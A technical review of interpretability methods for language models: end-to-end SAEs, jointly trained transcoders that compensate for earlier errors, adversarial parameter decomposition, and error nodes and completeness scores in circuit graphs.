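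A more specific check is whether an effect depends on changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran their experiments with every later attention pattern frozen at its normal values. Copies of the whole state kept 90% of their total effect. At the places where the whole state had no significant effect, the trained directions lost 75% of theirs. An SAE could be tested the same way, by giving the later layers the attention patterns from the original run and measuring the KL divergence again. An SAE that relies on redirected attention should do much worse, while one that preserves the original route should do about as well or better.

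Using a model without layer normalisation could also rule out the rescaling problem. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL. In such a model, a residual stream with a smaller norm gives every later layer weaker inputs, so an SAE could no longer shrink its output with little effect on the downstream loss. If end-to-end SAEs trained on these models still had much higher errors at later layers, scale would not be the reason.

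### Disagreement between random seeds

In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the random seed set a dictionary's starting weights and the choice and order of its training text. Local SAEs trained from two seeds learned similar features, as did two SAEs of the second end-to-end version. Two plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features, although their L0 and CE loss barely depended on the seed. Braun and colleagues take this to mean that many sets of features can produce the same output distribution through different paths.

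Bushnaq and colleagues have since found the same pattern in transcoders for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They matched each feature from one seed with the closest feature from the other, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. For transcoders that each replace one layer's MLP, the average was 0.81 with a local loss and 0.44 with an end-to-end loss. For cross-layer transcoders, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35.

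The gap is large and has appeared in two models with different kinds of dictionary, but different features can still perform the same computation. Suppose two seeds find the same feature, and 44% of its squared length lies in directions that later layers respond to. If the seeds agree exactly on that part and have unrelated values everywhere else, their cosine similarity is 0.44, even though both features have the same effect on the output. An end-to-end loss does little to make the seeds agree on the rest. The sparsity penalty used by Braun and colleagues partly discourages features from including insensitive directions, because a unit-length feature with more of its length in those directions needs a higher activation to have the same effect.

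Local training does not guarantee that SAEs learn the same features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across two random seeds. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the kind that Braun and colleagues used, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. The SAEs learned different features even though they all had to reproduce the same activations, which left them much less room to cause different computation in the later layers.

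Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group of unstable features reappeared in almost none. Together, the unstable features in each run still covered much the same part of activation space, so the SAEs seemed to divide one region in different ways. Deleting unstable features also damaged predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those fire.

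This explanation can account for only part of the end-to-end result. In the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the stable features contribute most of the prediction. The features of a plain end-to-end SAE differ so widely between seeds that many of the unstable ones must affect the output. They could still divide the same information in different ways, and repeating the subspace comparison on end-to-end SAEs would help show whether they do.

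Another objection is that these comparisons mostly use the directions that features write. The encoder determines which tokens a feature fires on, and it might be similar across seeds even if the written directions are not. Both seeds would then have found the same features and differ only in the directions they write for them. Karvonen's fine-tuning experiments give this a little support, since the written directions changed more than the encoder in three of four configurations. However, Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in local SAEs. An informal check of Braun and colleagues' SAEs also compared the tokens on which features fire, and the end-to-end seeds overlapped much less than the others. The objection therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

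Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement between seeds. A network may have many decompositions that are all faithful to its computation. Their own method for decomposing a model's weights, which they designed to be faithful, had agreement scores of only 0.48 and 0.52 for the two vectors that make up each component. It also trains on the output, so low agreement may be typical of output-based training whether or not the result is faithful.

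The outputs of later layers would be more informative here too. If two seeds have different features but the later layers still produce the same outputs, the seeds are probably using the same route. If the later layers' outputs differ in ways that affect the prediction, at least one seed has departed from the original computation.

### Adding a reconstruction term at later layers

Braun and colleagues' remedy is the second end-to-end version, which also penalises differences in the residual stream after the SAE:

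$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|_2^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_l$ sets the total weight of the new term, which the formula divides among the later layers. In their code, the KL term also has a weight of 0.5.

The extra term reduces performance only slightly, as the earlier comparisons of L0 and CE loss showed, and it removes most of the warning signs. Errors in later layers become very similar to those of the local SAE. Training with different seeds again produces similar features, and many of them resemble the ones local SAEs learn, although a separate group points in very different directions. Because ruling out most unusual routes to a low loss did not make the loss much worse, most of the benefit of end-to-end training seems to be available without them.

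The repair is incomplete at the SAE's own layer, where the second version's output is still 56% as long as the original at layer 6 and 32% at layer 10. Its directions there are about as inaccurate as the plain version's, somewhat better at layer 6 and worse at layer 10. Normalisation removes a pure change of length from the next layer's input, so that layer cannot restore the missing length. The new term penalises shrinkage, because the shortfall persists in the stream, but it is traded off against the sparsity penalty. $\beta_l$ was also 50 times smaller at layer 10 than at layer 6, which may be why the output there remained so short.

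Even when the later stream matches, the later layers may not have done their usual computation. According to the equation for the difference between the streams, a large error at the SAE's layer can disappear later only if some layers write something different that cancels it. This might be the model's normal error correction or an unusual response that the SAE learned to trigger, and the squared error is the same in both cases.

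The term works against the aim of letting the SAE drop features with no function. If a direction is idle and no later layer overwrites it, leaving it out adds the same squared error at every later layer. The total penalty is then $\beta_l\,\frac{L-l-1}{L-l}$ times the error at the SAE's layer, much as if the loss had included that error directly. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features. A penalty on $\hat w^{(j)} - w^{(j)}$ would avoid this problem, because leaving out an idle direction does not change what later layers write.

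Adding squared error at the SAE's own layer, as Karvonen does, is simpler and blocks the rescaling route more directly. If an SAE shrank its output to 31% of the original length, its squared error would be at least 48% of the original squared length. The added term also limits the use of dormant directions, since anything the SAE adds along them counts as error. But some of the dictionary's capacity then goes back to describing variance that the model does not use. Braun and colleagues suggested including this term but did not try it.

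Karvonen's comparison suggests that also requiring an SAE to reconstruct the original activations barely increases the downstream loss. He fine-tuned a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 80 active features, once on KL alone and once on a mixture of KL and squared reconstruction error. The final validation losses were almost identical, but training on KL alone gave a much worse reconstruction. This SAE had no sparsity penalty to encourage shrinkage, so the penalty cannot be the only reason that end-to-end training harms reconstruction. Both runs started from the same locally trained SAE, though, and a dictionary trained on KL from the beginning could learn features that are much harder to reconcile with the original activations.

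## Transcoders that compensate for one another's errors

When a model contains a single SAE, all later layers are original, and their frozen weights limit how they can respond to an altered activation. Replacement models often have a dictionary at every layer. If these dictionaries are trained together on a downstream loss, a later one can learn to correct the errors of an earlier one. The loss is then low even though neither dictionary reproduces the computation of the component it replaced.

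Bushnaq and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far. They trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per token, as in GPT-2 small, and its loss on held-out text is 2.71. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders trained to minimize the KL divergence between the original and altered model's outputs. The transcoders had an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer.

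### Three ways to run the same transcoders

When several transcoders are in the model, one has to decide what each of them receives as input. Write $x_l$ for the input to the MLP at layer $l$ in the original model, and $\hat x_l$ for the input at the same place once earlier transcoders have added their errors to the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues used three protocols, both for training and for testing:

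- Clean input: all four transcoders are in place, and each receives $x_l$. Their errors still reach the final output, but no transcoder receives another's errors.
- Error-propagating: all four are in place, and each receives $\hat x_l$.
- Single layer: one transcoder replaces one MLP, and the other three MLPs stay as they were.

A transcoder that computed exactly what its MLP computes would do equally well under all three.

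Transcoders that compensate for each other would do worse when the protocol changes. Suppose, for example, that the MLP at layer 2 writes 1 unit along a direction that matters for the prediction, and the MLP at layer 3 does not use that direction. The layer-2 transcoder has too few features and writes only 0.6. Under error-propagating training, the layer-3 transcoder can learn a feature that reads the direction and adds two-thirds of the value it reads. The total is then correct, $0.6 + \tfrac23 \times 0.6 = 1$, but the layer-3 transcoder does something that the original layer never did.

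On clean input, the same feature receives 1 instead of 0.6 and adds 0.67, so the total is 1.27. If the layer-3 transcoder is the only one in the model, the total is 1.67. Training on clean input allows the same kind of compensation with a different multiplier. A feature that adds 0.4 times its input gives the correct total on clean input, but only 0.84 when its input includes the layer-2 error.

The table shows the increase in CE loss for per-layer transcoders, each of which replaces one layer's MLP. It gives the best result where the training and test protocols match, and the range elsewhere.

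| Trained on | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with errors propagating |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |

A loss increase of 0.18 means the probability of the actual next token falls by about 16% on average (geometric mean), and an increase of 3 means it falls by 95%. The best transcoders therefore look like close substitutes for the MLPs under one protocol but make the model's predictions much worse under the other. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

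Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors propagating jointly learn a replacement model that accounts for both the MLPs' true computation and the systematic errors of earlier transcoders, rather than each simply approximating its own MLP.

### Ordinary fragility as an explanation

The largest increases, 2.9 to 3.5, are the weaker evidence for this conclusion. Transcoders trained on clean inputs have never received an input containing another transcoder's error, so they might fail on such inputs even if they haven't learned to compensate for errors.

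Errors also accumulate in other kinds of replacement models. *DifFRACT* (2026), which fits transcoders to the MLPs of an image generator, warns that small errors in each block can compound into substantial drift in the finished image. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but became less accurate when they replaced all the layers for every part of the image.

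The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained one layer at a time give a baseline for this kind of accumulation. They also used the KL loss, but each was trained with only original MLPs around it, so it had no other transcoder's errors to correct. Inserted alone, each raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. If the damage added up, four would raise it by 0.52 to 0.76, and inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. In this model, then, the combined damage from transcoders trained separately is not much worse than the sum of their individual damage.

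The jointly trained, clean-input transcoders do at least three times as much damage when errors propagate. Training them together made them more fragile, but not necessarily because they learned to compensate for one another's errors. Under the clean-input protocol, a transcoder's error never reaches the later transcoders, so an error in a direction that only later MLPs read does not increase the loss. Single-layer training does penalise such errors, because the original MLPs at later layers receive them and respond to them. The clean-input transcoders may therefore make large errors of this kind.

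### Failure on clean inputs

The opposite mismatch is harder to explain away. A transcoder trained with errors propagating has learned to work with corrupted inputs, but in this test it receives exactly the vectors that the original MLP received. If it had learned the MLP's function, these more accurate inputs should not make it perform worse. Yet the loss increase rose from 0.32 at best to between 1.6 and 2.2.

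All of this extra damage comes from the transcoders at layers 2 to 4. The first transcoder has no other transcoder before it, so its input and output are the same under both protocols.

Two milder explanations remain. First, the later transcoders may have adapted to a harmless shift in their inputs. If the first transcoder always adds a constant vector that the original MLP does not, later encoders will learn their thresholds with that vector present, and removing it will turn the wrong features on or off. The first transcoder would still approximate its MLP poorly on the MLP's real inputs, but it would not be performing another layer's computation.

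The second explanation is the original model's self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that some MLP neurons partly erase what earlier components wrote, so an original MLP that received an earlier error might correct some of it. A transcoder that faithfully reproduced this behaviour would do the same. The clean-input protocol removes the error from the transcoder's input but leaves it in the residual stream, so the transcoder can't respond to it. Some of the damage could therefore come from transcoders that faithfully reproduce self-repair.

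One could separate these explanations by keeping the transcoders at layers 1 and 2, restoring the original MLPs at layers 3 and 4, and letting errors propagate. If the loss rises, the later transcoders were making corrections that the original MLPs do not make. If it falls or stays the same, the original model can handle the early errors at least as well as the later transcoders can. Bushnaq and colleagues report neither this test nor how closely each transcoder's output matches its MLP's on clean inputs. Without these measurements, the experiment shows that the later transcoders do not stand in for their MLPs on ordinary inputs, and compensation is the most natural reason.

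The result applies most directly to replacement models whose dictionaries train together. Braun and colleagues put only one end-to-end SAE in the model at a time, so it had no other SAE's errors to compensate for. The closest match to that setup in this experiment is the transcoder trained one layer at a time, which Bushnaq and colleagues found to be the most robust kind. A single dictionary can still exploit the responses of the original layers after it, as in the examples of rescaling and dormant directions, but the protocol test provides little evidence about that.

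The experiment also doesn't show whether the problem lies in transcoders themselves or in how these were trained. Each set was trained under a single protocol. Training could instead switch at random between clean inputs, propagated errors and single-layer replacement, which would penalise any correction that works under only one of them. In the example above, a single multiplier at layer 3 can give a total of 1 under both of the first two protocols only if the layer-2 transcoder also writes the right amount.

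### How parameter decomposition restricts the solution

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also trains on the KL divergence at the output. It is designed to prevent unfaithful solutions by restricting what the explanation can consist of and testing it under many different deletions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method in this line, counts a component as active if it causally influences what follows. A transcoder feature counts as active when its activation passes a threshold, whether or not it affects the output.

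VPD works as follows.

1. It splits each weight matrix into many rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece $u_c v_c^\top$ reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along one direction, $u_c$. The model's own activation functions and attention stay in place. This closes a loophole that transcoders leave open, since a transcoder is a different and often much wider network that can compute functions the original MLP cannot. The limit to rank one also prevents a single piece from containing the whole matrix, which would explain nothing.

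2. It keeps track of whatever the pieces leave out. For each matrix,
$$W^{(l)} = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta^{(l)}$$
where the remainder $\Delta^{(l)}$ makes the sum exact. The pieces and the remainder together are always the original weights, so training cannot swap them for unrelated weights that happen to give the same output. The remainder could itself become a hiding place, so the loss penalises its size and the method treats it as unimportant on every input.

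3. A second neural network assigns each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 is a prediction that one can delete the piece there, wholly or partly, without changing the output. A penalty on these values prevents the method from calling everything important. A further penalty makes one piece that is important half the time cost more than two pieces that are each important a quarter of the time. Without it, one piece could combine two unrelated jobs that the model rarely does together.

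4. It deletes random amounts of the unimportant pieces. Each piece is multiplied by
$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$
where $r_c$ is random. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on, and a piece with importance 0 can take any strength. The remainder gets a random strength too. The KL loss then requires the altered model to match the original's output. This rules out the giant lookup table, because components that belong to other inputs would be partly on and would spoil the result.

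5. It also searches for the most damaging deletions. An adversary adjusts the $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the KL divergence as large as possible, and the pieces and importance values train against the deletions it finds. This closes the gap left by random sampling, which can miss rare combinations that do serious harm.

The random and adversarial KL losses each have a weight of one half. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the random version, and the adversary is the main addition in VPD.

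Random and adversarial deletion differ greatly when pieces cancel. Suppose two pieces write $+1$ and $-1$ along a direction that affects the output, so that deleting both changes nothing. If partial deletion keeps fractions $r_1$ and $r_2$ of them, their sum is $r_1 - r_2$. When both fractions are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average square of this sum is $\tfrac16$, while an adversary that keeps one piece and deletes the other makes it 1. For small changes, the KL divergence grows in proportion to this square, so the adversary does six times the average damage.

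With 100 such pairs along the same direction, the average over random deletions rises to about 17, but the adversary can reach $100^2 = 10{,}000$, so random deletions would barely reveal the problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, it could afterwards find deletions that made the reconstruction worse than random.

VPD would have a much weaker training target if it deleted exactly the unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say that it could easily score almost perfectly on that target, and that this would not show that it had captured more of the model's computation. This is a serious concern because the importance network is powerful. It reads all of the model's activations across the whole passage, including those at later tokens, and its stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It could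 do a good deal of the computation itself by choosing which pieces are on. Random and adversarial deletions limit this, because the network can guarantee that a piece is on but not that it is off.

### Stable scores, but not the best ones

VPD divided the model's 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use after training, and on average 205 were important at any one token.

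When Bushnaq and colleagues applied the three protocols to VPD, keeping only pieces with an importance above zero, the loss increased by 0.32 to 0.42, far less than with the mismatched transcoders. But transcoders tested as they were trained often did better than VPD. With 16 active features per layer, clean-input transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 on clean inputs, against about 0.42 for VPD. Single-layer transcoders tested as they were trained also did better than VPD, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19.

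Bushnaq and colleagues regard the lower scores as an expected consequence of faithfulness, because a model optimised for one pattern of errors will beat one that has not learned to compensate for that pattern. They may be right, but a method that was simply less accurate would also score lower, so the lower scores are not in themselves evidence of faithfulness.

The stability is more persuasive, though VPD had several advantages in this comparison. Its training deletes pieces from a random selection of matrices at each step, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this covers situations much like those in the protocols. The transcoders' training had no such variety. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens of text, while each set of transcoders trained on 500 million. Finally, VPD's importance network is defined on the original model's activations. Unless the evaluation recomputed the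 importance values from the altered activations, VPD could choose its pieces using the original activations even when errors propagated, while each transcoder had to choose its features from activations that contained those errors.

VPD's single-layer figure is also puzzling. An imperfect method should increase the loss less when it replaces one MLP than when it replaces four. The single-layer transcoders followed this pattern, but VPD's loss increase hardly changed. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the increase of just 0.23 that the paper reports for keeping only the important pieces in all 24 matrices, including those in attention. The two evaluations may differ in some way that the paper does not describe.

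Intermediate activations provide better evidence against a different route. VPD's loss does not require it to reproduce them, but under random deletions their squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version trained directly on this error. The later layers therefore received inputs almost as close to the originals as in that version. The plain end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues did not keep later activations close to the originals.

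VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary. When they compared a small and a large per-layer transcoder, 57% of the small transcoder's features had more than one close match in the large one. When they compared a small and a large VPD decomposition, only 2.7% of the small one's pieces did.

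The training objective also affected interpretability. In a test called intruder detection, a language model tries to pick the one text on which a feature was not active. VPD's pieces scored better than transcoders trained end-to-end and, once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1, about as well as locally trained transcoders. Braun and colleagues found no such drop in interpretability from end-to-end training on GPT-2 small, but they used a different test and the second version of their end-to-end method.

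### What the unimportant pieces still contain

A decomposition that had captured the whole computation would lose nothing when one deleted the unimportant pieces. VPD loses a fair amount:

| Parts of the model kept, without the remainder | CE loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
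| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the compute measure of Gao and colleagues, calculated from the original model's training curve. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the range of 8 to 27% with the 10% for the GPT-4 SAE, which replaced the activations at only one layer. Reaching similar figures with a decomposition of every layer is impressive, but the models differ enormously in size and in how long they trained, so the percentages are hard to compare.

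The loss is higher when all of the unimportant pieces are removed than when random amounts of them are left in, so together these pieces still do some of the model's computation. They are the counterpart of a dictionary's reconstruction error, and leaving them out raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

A stronger adversary can do much more damage with the same pieces. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary start afresh on 128 passages and run for a set number of optimisation steps, changing only the pieces that the method had marked as partly or wholly unimportant. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. At a divergence of 25, the altered model assigns almost no probability to tokens sampled from the original model.

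Some vulnerability of this kind is probably unavoidable. The faint noise that superposition produces normally averages out, but an adversary can make it add up. If 10,000 idle pieces each add or subtract $\varepsilon$ at random, their sum is typically about $100\,\varepsilon$. An adversary that deletes only the negative contributions raises it to about $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which is enough to change the output even though the model was not meaningfully using any of those pieces. If the method had to be completely robust, it would have to classify all of them as important.

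Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same deletion strengths for every passage in the evaluation batch, so that it had to find systematic flaws and could not tune itself to the noise in one passage. This makes noise a less convincing explanation for the collapse at 160 steps. They don't claim that noise fully explains it, since they suspect that much greater robustness is possible. They say they don't know how much robustness is necessary, and suggest asking which deletions a person would realistically make when studying or editing a model. By that standard, a failure that takes 160 steps of deliberate search to find may matter little, but it does mean that VPD's importance values cannot guarantee that the model is not using a piece.

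### A rival test on larger models

The protocol experiment compares a rival approach with the researchers' own method, on a single small model. Some details make bias less likely. Braun and Sharkey had helped propose end-to-end SAEs, so they were testing an idea they had once promoted. Bart Bussmann, who trained the transcoders, co-invented BatchTopK, the sparsity rule the transcoders use. The paper also reports the comparisons in which VPD did worse. Still, no other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and the model has only four layers in which errors can build up or cancel.

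In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The first outside results are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. On an intruder test where guessing scores 0.20, VPD's pieces scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small but only 0.20 and 0.22 on the two larger models. Ignoring small importance values did not help on the larger models.

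Cao and colleagues also tried to change a chosen feature by deleting the pieces that affected it most. For each deletion, they divided the change in the target feature by the change in other features, then compared the result with that of deleting random pieces. A score above 1 means the deletion was more precise than a random one. VPD scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on the three models, while their own method scored 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7.

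Cao and colleagues use a local loss that requires the pieces to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they come from and ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations. They argue that a training signal from the final output works poorly in deep models because it must pass back through every later layer. When they added the local loss to VPD, its interpretability score rose from 0.37 to 0.43 on GPT-2 small and from 0.20 to 0.25 on Gemma, but the change on Qwen, from 0.22 to 0.24, was within the margin of error. Edits with this version of VPD were still no better than random on GPT-2 small and Gemma, and about equal to random on Qwen. One would expect a larger improvement if weak training signals were VPD's main problem.

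Cao and colleagues also have a competing method to promote, and the setup may have put VPD at a disadvantage. Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to decompose all of a model's matrices together, and they warn that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model. The outside test also measures whether people can interpret and edit the pieces, not whether VPD stays accurate when the protocol changes. A decomposition could be faithful to the computation and still score badly on both measures, so it is unclear whether the stability Bushnaq and colleagues found in their small model carries over to larger ones.

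## Error nodes in circuit graphs

Replacing an activation with a dictionary's output removes the error from the model, and the only sign of this is a rise in the loss. Circuit analysis can instead include the error as part of a circuit, which is the set of parts a model uses for a particular behaviour and the connections between them.

### The error as part of the circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rewrite each activation as its features plus its error:

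$$a = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_d + e$$

The sum is exact, so the model computes what it did before. Each active feature is now a node in a graph, and so is the error at each place and token. To measure a node's effect, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that records how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". They ask how much $m$ would change if the node took its value from the other prompt. For the error node, a simple estimate is

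$$\text{effect of } e \approx \nabla_e m \cdot (e_{\text{other}} - e)$$

For most experiments they used a more accurate version, which averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. A circuit $C$ consists of the nodes with the largest effects. To test it, they set everything outside it to average values and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

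where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node at its average. This measures how much of the behaviour survives, which is weaker than the mechanistic faithfulness that Olah describes.

On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The later version of the paper, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), adds Gemma 2 2B, for which the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The comparison favors the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted both models and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs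 did less harm.

The errors in the Pythia SAEs make up only 1 to 17% of the variance, and variance is a poor guide to which of them matter:

| Where the SAE sits in Pythia-70M | Variance explained | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83 to 92% | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85 to 99% | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85 to 96% | 0.24 to 0.58 |

An error in the residual stream can damage everything that earlier layers have written to it, whereas an error in one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

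The errors alone were not enough to do the task, though. Deleting a few nodes from a circuit destroyed the model's performance, even with every error left in place. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes had a smaller share of the effect in circuits built from better SAEs. They suggest that this share could measure an SAE's quality.

### What the error nodes feed

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* traces the effects of the errors in Gemma 2 2B on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". When the researchers set the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages in all but the last two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still at their averages, restoring the normal values of as few as the top three features in layers 16 to 21 recovered all the lost faithfulness.

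In this task, much of the errors' effect may come from supplying inputs to later features. If so, a graph without the errors would show the right features near the end but not where they came from. The experiment does not prove that the errors play this role, because the restored features already carry the answer and could repair the output even if the errors normally affected it by another path.

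Restoring only the layer 18 feature for plural subjects did nothing, although the researchers had expected that one feature to account for the effect. Restoring 25 features at that layer brought faithfulness to only about 0.6. They suspect that the model computes some features gradually over several layers, so an SAE trained on any one layer captures only an unfinished version. The errors might also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed.

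Their replication also shows that average faithfulness can be misleading. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83 on average. The researchers then dropped prompts where the model had no strong preference between the two verbs, because these can make the denominator of the faithfulness score tiny. The average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

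### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from transcoders. If they simply replace every MLP with transcoders, the errors accumulate. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model then picks the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excludes the easiest ones. To study one prompt, they therefore add each error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. The outputs then match the original exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that this is because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right.

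An error node has edges going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there. To find out how often this happens, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The influence of one node on another along paths of any length is then

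$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They derive two scores from this, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as follows. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, and averages it over nodes according to their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without touching an error. For a single output node, these are

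$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t \big(1 - \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} A_{ts}\big)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,s}$$

where $w_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the output.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it compounds over the steps of a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens or features, completeness is 0.80 at any path length, while the replacement score is 0.64 for two-step paths and 0.41 for four-step paths.

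This explains a difference in the results of Ameisen and colleagues. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The amount of error at each step is nearly the same, but the cross-layer graphs have shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two prompts, but shorter paths could account for nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage in replacement score.

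Newer dictionaries score somewhat higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares several ways of choosing which features are active.

| Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
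| *CLT-Forge*, cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, BatchTopK version | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, main version | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The models and prompts differ, so these figures can't be used as a ranking. Even within one study, the number of active features affects the scores. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU dictionary had the worst reconstruction of the four kinds tested but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 features per token, compared with 360 for the main version. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) covers the extreme case, a graph of all the original MLP neurons. This graph has a replacement score of exactly 1 because there is no reconstruction error, but it may be no easier to understand than the model.

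The scores also depend on what counts as explained. Ameisen and colleagues usually prune their graphs and then treat the pruned nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and a more readable one with 55 nodes had 0.70. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, are stricter and give credit only for features that someone has placed in a group.

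Even when the average is good, a graph can explain almost nothing about a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

### How a downstream loss changes the accounting

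Marks et al. and Ameisen et al. used dictionaries trained on local losses, which penalise the length of the error. A downstream loss penalises only the error's net effect on the output, so the error can grow while that effect shrinks.

Suppose an error has a length of 3 in some direction, and the gradient of a logit in that direction is 0.1. The error then adds 0.3 to the logit. If an intermediate feature has a gradient of 1 in the same direction, the error also adds 3 to that feature's input. If the feature's total input is 5, 60% of it is unexplained.

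These numbers are compatible if the error's effects along different paths mostly cancel. Suppose the feature raises the logit by 0.5 per unit, so the error contributes 1.5 through it, and the error's other paths contribute $-1.2$. A downstream loss rewards this kind of cancellation, as in the earlier example of two directions with opposite effects on the logits.

Leaving this error node out of the graph moves the logit by just 0.3, so the circuit appears to explain the output. But the intermediate feature's input drops from 5 to 2, and the feature may fall below its threshold and become inactive. The two kinds of graph would also treat the node differently. Marks and colleagues calculate a node's net effect, which is 0.3 here, while Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values, which count both paths, for a total of 2.7.

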